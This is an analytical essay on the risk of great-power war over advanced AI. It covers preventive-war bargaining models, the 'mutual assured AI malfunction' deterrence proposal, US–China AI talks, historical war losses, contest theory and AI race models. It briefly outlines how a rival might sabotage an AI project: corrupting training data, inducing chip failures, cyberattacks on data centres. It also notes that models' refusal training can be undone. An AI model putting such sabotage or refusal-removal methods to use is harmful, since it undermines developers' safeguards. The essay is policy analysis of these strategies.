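Fully informed parties may fight even if no shift in power is coming, because victory can bring a lasting advantage. The economists Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain in their survey *Economics of Conflict* (2007), which includes their own 2000 work on this subject, that a party that cares enough about the future may choose war despite the immediate benefits of settling.

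Suppose two equal rivals share 100 a year, and each must spend 25 on weapons to keep its half, leaving it with 25. A war this year would destroy half of the remaining 50, and the winner would take the other 25. Next year the winner would have the whole 100 and need no weapons. With even odds, each side can expect 12.5 this year and 50 next year from war, compared with 25 in each year from peace. Each side therefore prefers war if it gives next year more than half as much weight as this year. If the winner kept the whole 100 for many more years, even quite impatient parties would fight.

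Caring about the future usually makes people who expect to meet again cooperate. Here it makes them more inclined to fight, because one fight could end the rivalry permanently. Both rivals would do better still by disarming and keeping 50 each, but neither can trust the other to stay disarmed. President Eisenhower wondered in 1953 whether the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. The temptation to fight would be greatest for parties with linear values and long horizons, who would weigh one destructive war against billions of years of undivided control.

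Rulers may also want a war that would make their country worse off. In another of Powell's models, the faction in power fights because victory would help it stay there. Suppose that whichever faction is out of power gets 10% of the country's resources. The rulers have a 50% chance of keeping power in peacetime, a 60% chance of winning a war, and a 90% chance of keeping power if they win. They prefer war to every deal the other country would accept, as long as war destroys less than about 28% of the resources at stake. A ruler whom AI had made completely secure at home would lose this motive, since victory could not make him any safer, but nobody at home could stop him from fighting for other reasons.

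### Deterrence by sabotage

Delaney argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war shortly before one state builds superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the prospect of attack could keep the peace instead. They reason that a country racing for superintelligence would either dominate its rivals or lose control of a machine that endangered everyone, so the rivals would disable the project before it finished, and the leader would foresee this and not try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

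A rival would have many options short of war. It could begin by spying, then secretly sabotage the project by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. It could then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and bomb the data centre only if everything else failed. Burying the data centre would not solve the leader's problem, because Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a buried one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and saboteurs could recruit insiders or strike during construction.

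In the bargaining model, sabotage is a preventive war that destroys very little. This makes a rival more willing to start one, but it also limits the harm. If sabotage works, it stops the shift in power that might have led to a much bigger war. To keep the conflict limited, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to say in advance which actions would provoke which responses, to build large data centres far from cities, and to accept inspections so that rivals don't bomb centres that only run chatbots. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

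The scheme works only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising but warns that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks useless, leaving only the threat of missile strikes and making the standoff dangerously unstable. Training runs also often fail for ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as useful cover for saboteurs, but a government might also blame a rival for an accident. And because AI improves gradually, there is no clear moment, like a missile launch, when a rival has plainly gone too far.

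Other critics prefer not to rely on threats of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however progress unfolds, and to make its AI systems harder to disable. But resilience has a drawback in the MAIM scheme, because if a project can survive sabotage, rivals can stop it only by force.

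### Whether rivals would really attack

A government would have to be very worried to attack a nuclear power over an AI project. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what could lead to such an attack. The newsletter Import AI summarises the paper as concluding that it could happen if people believe in powerful AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Burdette and his colleagues at the low end of opinion on how likely preventive war is, and Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end.

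Rivals have good reasons to doubt that a leader in AI could safely disarm them. In a podcast episode presented by Luisa Rodriguez, two guests argue that AI would change the nuclear balance only if it made a first strike almost perfect. A strike 95% effective against 300 warheads would still leave 15, enough to destroy many cities. The guests think cyberattacks on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are the most plausible way around this problem, and they accept that very fast AI progress could create dangerous periods of vulnerability.

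Doubt of this kind makes war less likely. Suppose the declining side in the earlier example thought the shift in power had only a one-in-four chance of happening. It would then fight only if war destroyed less than about 9%, down from 31%. But doubt has this effect only if the side's leaders share it, and every impressive new model might weaken it. They also might not learn that the shift was certain until it was too late to prevent it.

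### Whether a leader could reassure its rivals

A leader that did not want to dominate anyone would still have to convince others of this. Patell and Guest conclude that this would be difficult for the United States if everyone were certain that it was about to gain overwhelming power, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty. They describe two obstacles. The gains from breaking a promise could be so large that no ordinary penalty would deter it, and a government that meant its promise might later change its mind or lose an election.

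Making large sacrifices does little to prove that a government is peaceful. A peaceful government would make them to avoid a preventive war, but an aggressive one would sacrifice at least as much, because it needs time to become strong enough to dominate. Public promises are also weak assurances. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and a country that had outgrown the rest of the world would have less need for a good reputation abroad.

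Verified limits on AI would be more convincing. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that treaties without verification would be ineffective, because each side would fear that the other was working in secret. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine a data centre's code and report only whether it complied. Rivals would also need to know that no secret data centres existed, and Patell and Guest note that this might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Verification also has to be fast. If a cheating country could win within weeks, inspectors who visited twice a year would discover the breach too late for anyone to act.

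AI might make promises credible. A developer could train its systems to refuse to help attack another country, so that a future president who wanted to break the promise would lack the means. If this worked perfectly, it would solve the commitment problem by making cheating impossible rather than just discouraging it. Patell and Guest think it is far from working. Users still get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. The system would also have to refuse to build a successor without the same restriction. Even a system that followed the restriction might invent things for peaceful purposes that soldiers could use later. And a restriction nobody could remove would be dangerous if it contained a mistake.

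Leaders could also offer rivals a share of the gains. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, proposes that America wait until it is clearly going to win, then offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits if it accepts limits on AI. That seems too late, because the shift in power would be nearly complete. China would have little more than America's word, and the most dangerous period would already have passed. An earlier offer would be more useful, especially if America handed over something China could keep, such as chips or an agreed part of the Moon. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some of its new strength, because doing so may save it from attack.

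Patell and Guest consider putting assets in escrow, so that the leader would lose them if it broke its word. In the earlier example with 20% destruction, a rising side that had promised to split the income equally could raise its share from 50 to 72 by fighting, so the deposit would have to be worth more than 22% of all future income. Someone the rising side could not overpower would have to hold it. A leader with diminishing values would be easier to trust. If it valued its holdings at their square root, taking the last tenth of the solar system from its rivals would add only about 5% to the value of what it already had, compared with about 11% for a leader with linear values.

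### The American–Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China, the two countries most likely to face this problem, have cautiously begun to discuss AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never said this before.

During Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November, and sign a memorandum on military communication in a crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. President Trump also told reporters that America would not slow down. He said it led by a year or more and that a country in the lead does not open its technology to others. Published comparisons of open models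 suggest a much shorter lead, though they leave out unreleased systems.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that neither side would launch a major operation without a human. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he considered this separate from the competition for AI supremacy. The Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was broader and vaguer. Xi said the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

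Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the summit as unusually warm but without a major breakthrough.

If an AI system failed and one government suspected the other of sabotage, a quick explanation through the incident channel might prevent retaliation. The promise about military decisions could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but neither side can easily check whether the other keeps it. Neither agreement limits how far one country can pull ahead or guarantees the other a share of the gains. The chip controls are meant to preserve the American lead, and if the Chinese government took Trump's estimate of that lead seriously,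 it would have more reason to worry about its future position.

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Trump has about two years left in office, and Xi is 73.

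## What great-power wars have destroyed

Bargaining theory can explain why great powers might fight over AI or space, but not how much a war would destroy. The best evidence on that comes from past wars, which killed enormous numbers of people and ruined whole economies, though twentieth-century economies recovered surprisingly quickly.

### Deaths, lost output and recovery

The Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 began with a revolt in Bohemia and drew in Sweden, France, Spain and most of the German states. It killed perhaps 4.5 to 8 million people, mostly through hunger and disease. Historians estimate that the Holy Roman Empire, where most of the fighting took place, lost between 15 and 35% of its population. It did not regain its pre-war numbers until the early eighteenth century. Nobody kept national accounts, so any figure for lost output is a rough guess. If output fell in line with population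 and then recovered steadily over the seventy years after the peace, the Empire lost the equivalent of 5 to 12 years of pre-war production in that period, not counting losses during the war.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected estimates of deaths in 565 conflicts since the year 1. The estimates run from 14.7 to 18.4 million for the First World War and from 48 to 85 million for the Second. The middle estimates equal about 0.9% and 3.2% of the world's population at the time. The low and high estimates for the Second World War differ by 37 million deaths, about twice the highest estimate for the First.

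The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated the main combatants' output for each year. His figures, rounded here, show how far output fell and when it passed its earlier peak.

| Economy | Fall in output | Year it passed its earlier peak |
|---|---|---|
| France, First World War | 35% (1913–18) | 1923 |
| Germany, First World War | 35% (1913–19) | 1927 |
| Germany, Second World War | 65% (1944–46) | 1956 |
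| Japan, Second World War | 50% (1943–45) | 1953 |

Output at the wartime peaks was largely weapons, so living standards recovered on a somewhat different schedule from total output. By the late 1960s, both Germany and Japan were richer than they would have been if their pre-war growth had continued.

Germany and Japan recovered fast partly because most of their engineers and skilled workers survived. Germany had more industrial machinery in 1945 than in 1936, despite the bombing, because it had invested so heavily in war production. Japan lost about a quarter of its physical wealth. The United States, whose economy had roughly doubled during the war, also helped both countries recover with food, loans and a market for their exports.

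The loss of life was permanent. In the Second World War, the Soviet Union lost about 27 million people, and the Nazis and their collaborators murdered about six million Jews. The world still has fewer Jews than it had in 1939. Many political losses were also lasting. The First World War brought down the German, Austrian, Russian and Ottoman monarchies. The Second left Germany divided and eastern Europe under Communist rule for four decades. Both wars therefore had a more lasting effect on who held power than on the amount of resources there was to control.

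### Whether great-power war is declining

People have thought before that war was dying out. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of prediction methods, quotes the historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that even a hasty reader of European history could see war steadily declining. The Taiping Rebellion, under way in China at the time, killed some 20 million people.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a much more careful case in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He argued that violence of every kind, from homicide to war between states, had declined over the centuries, especially relative to population. His explanations ranged from international peacekeeping to better personal hygiene, according to a review by the political scientist Dan Reiter, *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (2020). Great powers have not fought each other directly since China and the United States did in the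 Korean War, which ended in 1953. If they had continued to fight about two wars a century, the chance of so long a gap would be about 23%, which is mild evidence that something has changed.

Sceptics reply that wars vary too much in size for a few quiet decades to prove anything. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. Most killed fewer than 10,000 soldiers, but the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Deaths in the larger wars follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance that a war kills more than x soldiers is proportional to x^(−0.53). A war ten times as deadly is therefore only about 3.4 times as rare.

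Clauset found that wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, but every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated histories in which the odds of war never changed. Of these, 62% contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, and 11% contained one as violent as 1914–39. Under the same model, the chance of another war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century.

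He also calculated that the post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years before anyone could confidently distinguish it from luck. If the rate of large wars halved after 1939, his test could not have detected it yet, and he accepts that a modest change may have occurred.

Cirillo and Taleb make a similar argument from waiting times. Conflicts that killed at least five million people have come 93 years apart on average, so if they occur at random, the chance of going sixty years without one is about 52%. But when they scale past deaths to today's population, the average gap is only 35 years, and the chance falls to about 18%. This measure is closer to the one Pinker prefers, and it supports him more than Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge, though not enough to settle the question.

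Other statisticians do find changes. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) found, without choosing any dates in advance, that the distribution of war sizes shifted around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and also around the 1830s and 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) also reports an identifiable change in the series of 95 wars. These results suggest that an exceptionally violent period ended around 1950, which is a weaker claim than a steady decline over centuries, and they cannot rule out another such period.

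The political scientist Bear Braumoeller counted uses of force as well as wars and found no long-term decline in how often they occur or how deadly they are. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports one exception: new conflicts began less often at the end of the Cold War. Pinker told National Geographic that Braumoeller had counted trivial shots alongside major wars. Firing cruise missiles into Sudan in 1998, for example, carried much less risk of escalation than invading Iraq in 2003. Pinker's objection to counting disputes is fair, but it does not refute Braumoeller's finding that wars are as likely as ever to become enormous.

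Reiter mostly accepted Braumoeller's conclusion. But he noted in 2020 that, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine, the world had gone seventeen years without a war between states, the longest such period since before Napoleon. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended that period in 2022.

### How bad the worst war could be

Braumoeller estimated that a war that has passed 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as the First World War, and about a 1% chance of becoming more intense than any international war of the past two centuries. At fifty wars a century, a 1% chance per war implies about a 40% chance of at least one war that intense each century. He put the chance of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1% of the world's population at about 13% per century.

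Governments may not recognise such a war when it starts. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studies how wars grow, using yearly death counts from 1946 to 2008. In these data, a war's yearly deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold the next year as to fall to a tenth. Very large civil wars tended to wind down, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. The evidence on wars between states is thin, because only 18 in the data lasted more than a year. Braumoeller explains that leaders hate to lose, so they take a series of steps that each seem reasonable at the time.

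Heavy tails also make past averages misleading. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve so heavy-tailed that, taken literally, the average death toll of a war would be infinite. When they capped deaths at the world's population, the average for large conflicts was roughly two to three times the historical average. That historical figure is too low because the rare wars that would raise it most have probably not happened yet.

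However, extending a curve far past the data is risky. If Clauset's power law continued indefinitely, the chance of a war with ten times the battle deaths of the Second World War would be about 15% per century, and the chance of a war with eight billion battle deaths would be about 2%. The second figure is absurd because nearly everyone on Earth would have to die in battle. The war record gives good reason to think a war worse than any so far is possible, but it cannot show how likely a war is to kill everyone.

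### Allison's sixteen cases

Average rates may understate the danger when a rising power challenges a dominant one. In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison found that twelve of sixteen such rivalries over five centuries had ended in war. He called this pattern the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. The four peaceful cases were Portugal and Spain at the time of the Treaty of Tordesillas, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth century, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990.

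Critics object mainly to how Allison chose his cases. He had no fixed numerical test for which powers were rising or dominant, and a rivalry that led to a famous war is easier to notice than one that faded away. Some of the wars also fit the theory badly. When Japan attacked the United States in 1941, the American economy was about five times as large as Japan's, so Japan was not about to overtake it. In 1914 Germany had already overtaken Britain in much of industry, and its leaders were more worried about Russia's growth.

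Even if Allison's list were perfect and its rivalries were independent, twelve wars in only sixteen cases would be compatible with an underlying rate of war anywhere from about 48 to 93%. If he had missed ten peaceful rivalries, the share ending in war would drop from 75% to 46%. All twelve wars began before any country had nuclear weapons, and both rivalries since then have stayed peaceful.

In the model in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016), the effect of a rival's rise on the risk of conflict depends on how far behind the rival starts. If a poor rival is far behind, narrowing the gap makes conflict less likely, because the rival then has more to lose. If the gap is already small, narrowing it further can make conflict more likely, because the dominant power becomes more aggressive even as the rising power becomes less so. As in the theory of preventive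 war, the dominant power may be the more dangerous side because it has the most to lose from change.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. It might have used that lead to destroy the Soviet nuclear programme, or to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted inspections or left eastern Europe.

Several prominent people favoured preventive war or the threat of it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if Americans were truly realistic, they would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it could threaten them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the threat of war to force the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons. Winston Churchill privately urged a showdown while only the United States had such weapons, and the mathematician John von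 Neumann favoured a preventive attack.

The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. According to *Colder Wars*, an essay about war in space, a nuclear first strike is appealing because attackers can strike everywhere at once, do devastating damage, overcome any defence and give almost no warning. American forces in the 1940s could do little of this. They had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. Crews needed days to assemble them, and propeller-driven bombers would have had to fly for hours through Soviet airspace. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun western Europe.

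American leaders also had political and moral reasons for restraint. Most American soldiers had gone home, the public was tired of war, and many officials found an unprovoked attack repugnant. Leaders also thought they had more time. Intelligence analysts considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

The nuclear monopoly also gave the United States little power to coerce. Communists took control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June. An attack in 1948 would have killed millions and might have failed, so American restraint is only weak evidence that a future leader would hold back. If a lead in AI allowed a country to disable its rivals' weapons with few deaths, most of the practical objections would disappear, leaving only the moral and political ones.

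### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would destroy its bombs only when the controls were working.

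The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls, and insisted on keeping its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

Each side proposed that the other take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own programme and opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether Soviet scientists had stopped work on theirs. Afterwards, American engineers would still have known how to build more.

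Historians disagree about whether the Baruch Plan could have succeeded with milder terms. Baruch's stand on the veto made agreement harder, but in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and he may never have meant to stop it. The failure shows that willingness to share control in principle is not enough if one side must give up its protection first. AI would pose the same difficulty, because a country that deleted its best models would still know how to train them.

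### How much delay costs

The economic damage from past wars was mostly delay, usually of one or two decades. A delay that short would put almost none of the accessible universe out of reach. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so some galaxies are already too far away for anything leaving Earth to reach, even at the speed of light, and others pass out of reach every year. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion a year.

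A short calculation confirms this. The limit of reach is now 16.5 billion light years away and, measured at today's scale, comes about one light year closer each year. The reachable volume is proportional to the cube of that distance, so each year it shrinks by 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so each year of delay loses three or four of them.

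| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that the relative loss is what matters, so there is little reason to rush. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than one part in five billion.

By the same reasoning, a war's chance of causing permanent loss matters far more than the delay it causes. Suppose a war would set back the settlement of space by a century and had a 1% chance of causing human extinction. On a linear view, the expected loss from extinction would be about 500,000 times the loss from the delay. A permanent worldwide tyranny could be almost as bad as extinction for anyone who rejected its values. Nazi Germany lasted only twelve years because other countries defeated it, but a tyranny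 that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies to defeat it.

This comparison gives every period equal weight. If each year instead counts 1% less than the year before, starting an endless future a century late loses about 63% of its value. Delay can also hurt one country even if the world as a whole loses little, since its rivals might claim the solar system while it rebuilds.

### Why the next recovery might be different

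Past recoveries are weak evidence that humanity would recover from a war fought with much more destructive weapons. Nobody would be left to study a war that killed everyone, so anyone who studies past wars will find that humanity survived them all, even if it did so only by luck. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could not have harmed anyone in Australia, whereas a modern war could spread across the whole world.

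Countries now have about 12,000 nuclear warheads. Some climate modellers estimate that soot from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Others think these models assume too much soot. Even the worst of these estimates leaves billions of survivors, which suggests that nuclear war alone would probably not cause extinction. Engineered diseases might be more dangerous, because they could reach people far from any fighting. War could also increase other risks by making countries less willing to cooperate. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* suggests that preventing such conflict might therefore also help prevent future pandemics.

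Survivors might also rebuild much more slowly than Germany and Japan did after World War II. Those countries could import food and machinery from the United States, whose economy the war had barely damaged. If a war ruined the United States, China and Europe, survivors would have no comparable economy to import from.

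## How much a race for a prize burns

Rivals can waste much of what they hold without fighting. If two companies lobby for the same licence, both pay their lobbyists but only one gets the licence. Economists call this a contest, a competition in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize and can't recover what they spend. Lawsuits, election campaigns and arms races work this way, and so would a race to build the most capable AI or to reach the asteroids first.

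### Tullock's contest

In the standard model, which comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the rivals' total spending. A company that spends $30 million against a competitor's $10 million therefore has a 75% chance. Corchón's 2007 survey, *The theory of contests*, derives how much sensible rivals would spend.

Suppose that one rival spends x, the others together spend y, and the prize is worth V. The rival can expect a profit of Vx/(x + y) − x. One more unit of spending raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so it keeps spending until the gain from the last unit, Vy/(x + y)², has fallen to 1, which is what the unit costs. If n equal rivals all do this, y is (n − 1)x, and each rival spends

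x = (n − 1)V/n².

Together they spend n times that, or (n − 1)/n of the prize. The table shows the result for a prize worth 100.

| Number of rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Average profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 11 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Two rivals together spend the equivalent of half the prize, and ten spend 90% of it. Each has the same chance of winning as if nobody had spent anything, so all of them would gain from a ban on the contest. The race is therefore negative-sum, meaning it leaves the parties with less in total than they could have had. But no rival can safely stop alone, and even a truce is fragile because, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out, a rival who spent a tiny amount would be almost certain to win if nobody else spent anything.

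A larger prize also attracts more rivals. In one version of the model, anyone can join the contest or do productive work instead. If the work yields 1 and the prize is worth 100, people keep joining until there are ten rivals, who together waste 90 competing for it.

Rivals spend less when luck matters more. If doubling a rival's spending raised its odds by only about 41%, two equal rivals would together spend a quarter of the prize's value instead of half. At the other extreme, where the biggest spender always wins, two equal rivals do best by each choosing their spending at random, anywhere from nothing to the full value of the prize. On average, their combined spending equals the prize's value. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries calculated in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* that combined spending in such contests exceeds the value of the prize 44 to 50% of the time.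 A race in which the first to arrive takes everything may be closer to this extreme than to Tullock's version.

A race wastes less when one side is the clear favourite. Suppose one side would have a 90% chance of winning if both spent the same amount. By Corchón's formula, each side then spends 9 on a prize of 100, for a total of 18, because spending more would do little to change either side's chance of winning. So an AI race with one side far ahead might waste less than a race between two countries that are almost level.

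But rivals may not all want to end the contest. A side that values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as its opponent does better by racing than by tossing a coin for it, because it can expect to outspend its opponent. A party with linear values might be in this position against one with diminishing values, and would want better than even terms before it agreed to stop.

Sometimes rivals compete for each other's output instead of an outside prize. In a model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas review, two sides divide their resources between weapons and production, then contest everything they have produced. If they start out equal, each puts half of its resources into weapons. If one starts with 60 and the other with 40, each puts 25 into weapons and can expect to end up with 25. The poorer side puts a larger share of its resources into weapons because it has more to gain by taking the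 other's output, and this wipes out the richer side's advantage. A country that outgrew its rivals might therefore keep less of its lead than one would expect from its output, unless it was so far ahead that they could not match its weapons.

Only part of what rivals spend is wasted. Corchón notes that a government concerned with general welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights but might subsidise a research contest. An AI race produces discoveries that other people can use, and a race to the Moon produces better rockets. The waste is what rivals spend only to stay ahead of each other, for example on duplicate research programmes whose results they keep secret.

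### Prizes larger than anyone's wealth

Rivals can't spend more than they have, but these results ignore that limit. Suppose two rivals own 1 unit of resources each and compete for a prize worth a billion units, which is roughly how the sun's energy compares with the part that reaches the Earth. Under the formula, each would spend 250 million units. They have only 2 units between them, so even if they spent everything, they would waste the equivalent of two billionths of the prize. Borrowing would not change this much, because lenders can only lend resources that exist now.

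If value grows in proportion to resources, and resources in space count, that loss is negligible, though the rivals would have spent everything that could have paid for food, medicine and housing during the race.

The limit also protects the prize only if the race ends before the rivals receive any of the winnings. If the prize comes in instalments, each instalment can fund the competition for the next. The two rivals in the earlier example, who shared 100 a year and spent half of it on weapons, were in this position.

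The waste shrinks further if each extra unit of the prize is worth less to the rivals than the last. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) models rivals who compete for shares of a prize. The fraction they burn falls towards zero as the prize grows if their values diminish in this way, but stays the same if they value their shares linearly. For example, rivals who value their shares at the square root spend ten times as much on a prize 100 times as large, so the fraction falls to a tenth of what it was. Dickson and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the old puzzle of why lobbyists spend so little compared with the value of the laws they try to influence. It also suggests that governments wanting only comfort and security would waste little on a race for the solar system, while a few parties with linear values might spend all they had.

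### Racing to build AI

A race can destroy a prize worth far more than the rivals' wealth if racing damages the prize. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race of this sort, in which the teams give up safety instead of money.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

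Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival. But the chance that its AI would cause a disaster also rises by ε, which matters only if the team wins, and it wins with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting safety when these effects balance, at s = μ/(en). With two teams and μ = e = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

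The table gives the chance of disaster for this case and some others, worked out from the model's formulas.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, capability counts for more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

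Less enmity makes the race safer because losing to a rival matters less. Giving capability more weight also makes it safer, because cutting corners then gains a team less ground. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, so Armstrong and colleagues favour merging projects. But extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With full enmity and μ, the weight on capability, at 10, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

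Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that discovers it is weak can win only by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e. If it were any safer, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. So the leader takes large risks when it knows a rival is close behind, and becomes more careful as its lead grows.

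This complicates bargaining theory's case for openness. Rivals who know each other's strength are less likely to blunder into a war, but they may race more recklessly. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements. Openness seems more useful if the teams are negotiating a limit on the race, and secrecy if they have no prospect of one.

The percentages deserve little weight. The model assumes that a team that ignored safety completely would certainly cause a disaster, and that a team could remove all danger by going slowly enough. If neglecting safety raised the risk only to 10%, rivals would have more reason to neglect it, but the worst outcome would be much less likely. The model also leaves out regulators, and small accidents that might frighten the teams into slowing down. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey put the risk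 from reckless competition at 17%, far below most figures in the table, though their estimate covers only a few years and many kinds of harm.

The model is more convincing about why this kind of race is so wasteful. As with war, on a linear view even a small added risk of human extinction would matter far more than any money the companies spent.

### Hanson's wildfire

A race to colonize space could also deplete the prize, because colonists could use the resources they capture as fuel. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes how colonists might burn most of the easily used resources they reach without any of them planning it.

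In Hanson's model, a probe lands at a star, builds industry there, then launches probes towards other stars. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it. Colonists differ in how they use what they find, and their descendants tend to behave as they did.

Suppose colonists at the front launch a thousand probes from each star and ten survive to settle new ones. Their numbers would grow tenfold every generation. But colonists who left sooner or flew faster could lose more probes, still replace themselves, and take the next stars before the others arrived. Their descendants would compete in the same way until only one probe from each star survived on average and numbers at the front stopped growing. By then, the colonists at the front would have put all their surplus into speed, and any who had used part of it for comfort, art or a lasting civilisation would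 have fallen behind.

Those who fall behind may also keep burning resources, using whatever is left to try to catch up, if they have inherited the habits of those at the front. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The resources left behind could be very valuable. They might include most of a star's light and mass, which would take too long to exploit to help anyone in a hurry. Hanson was partly trying to explain why the sky looks unused. A survey of 230 nearby stars similar to the sun had found that the matter around each star was intercepting less than 1% of its light, and he argued that a wave of alien colonists could have passed through long ago and left the stars looking this way.

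Hanson returned to the argument in 2008 in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, adding that the burned region need not stay empty. If a few colonists remained at some of the stars, they could resettle the rest of the region, though only with the resources the race had not consumed. Leaving them behind would slow the colonization front very little, so the race would select only weakly against it.

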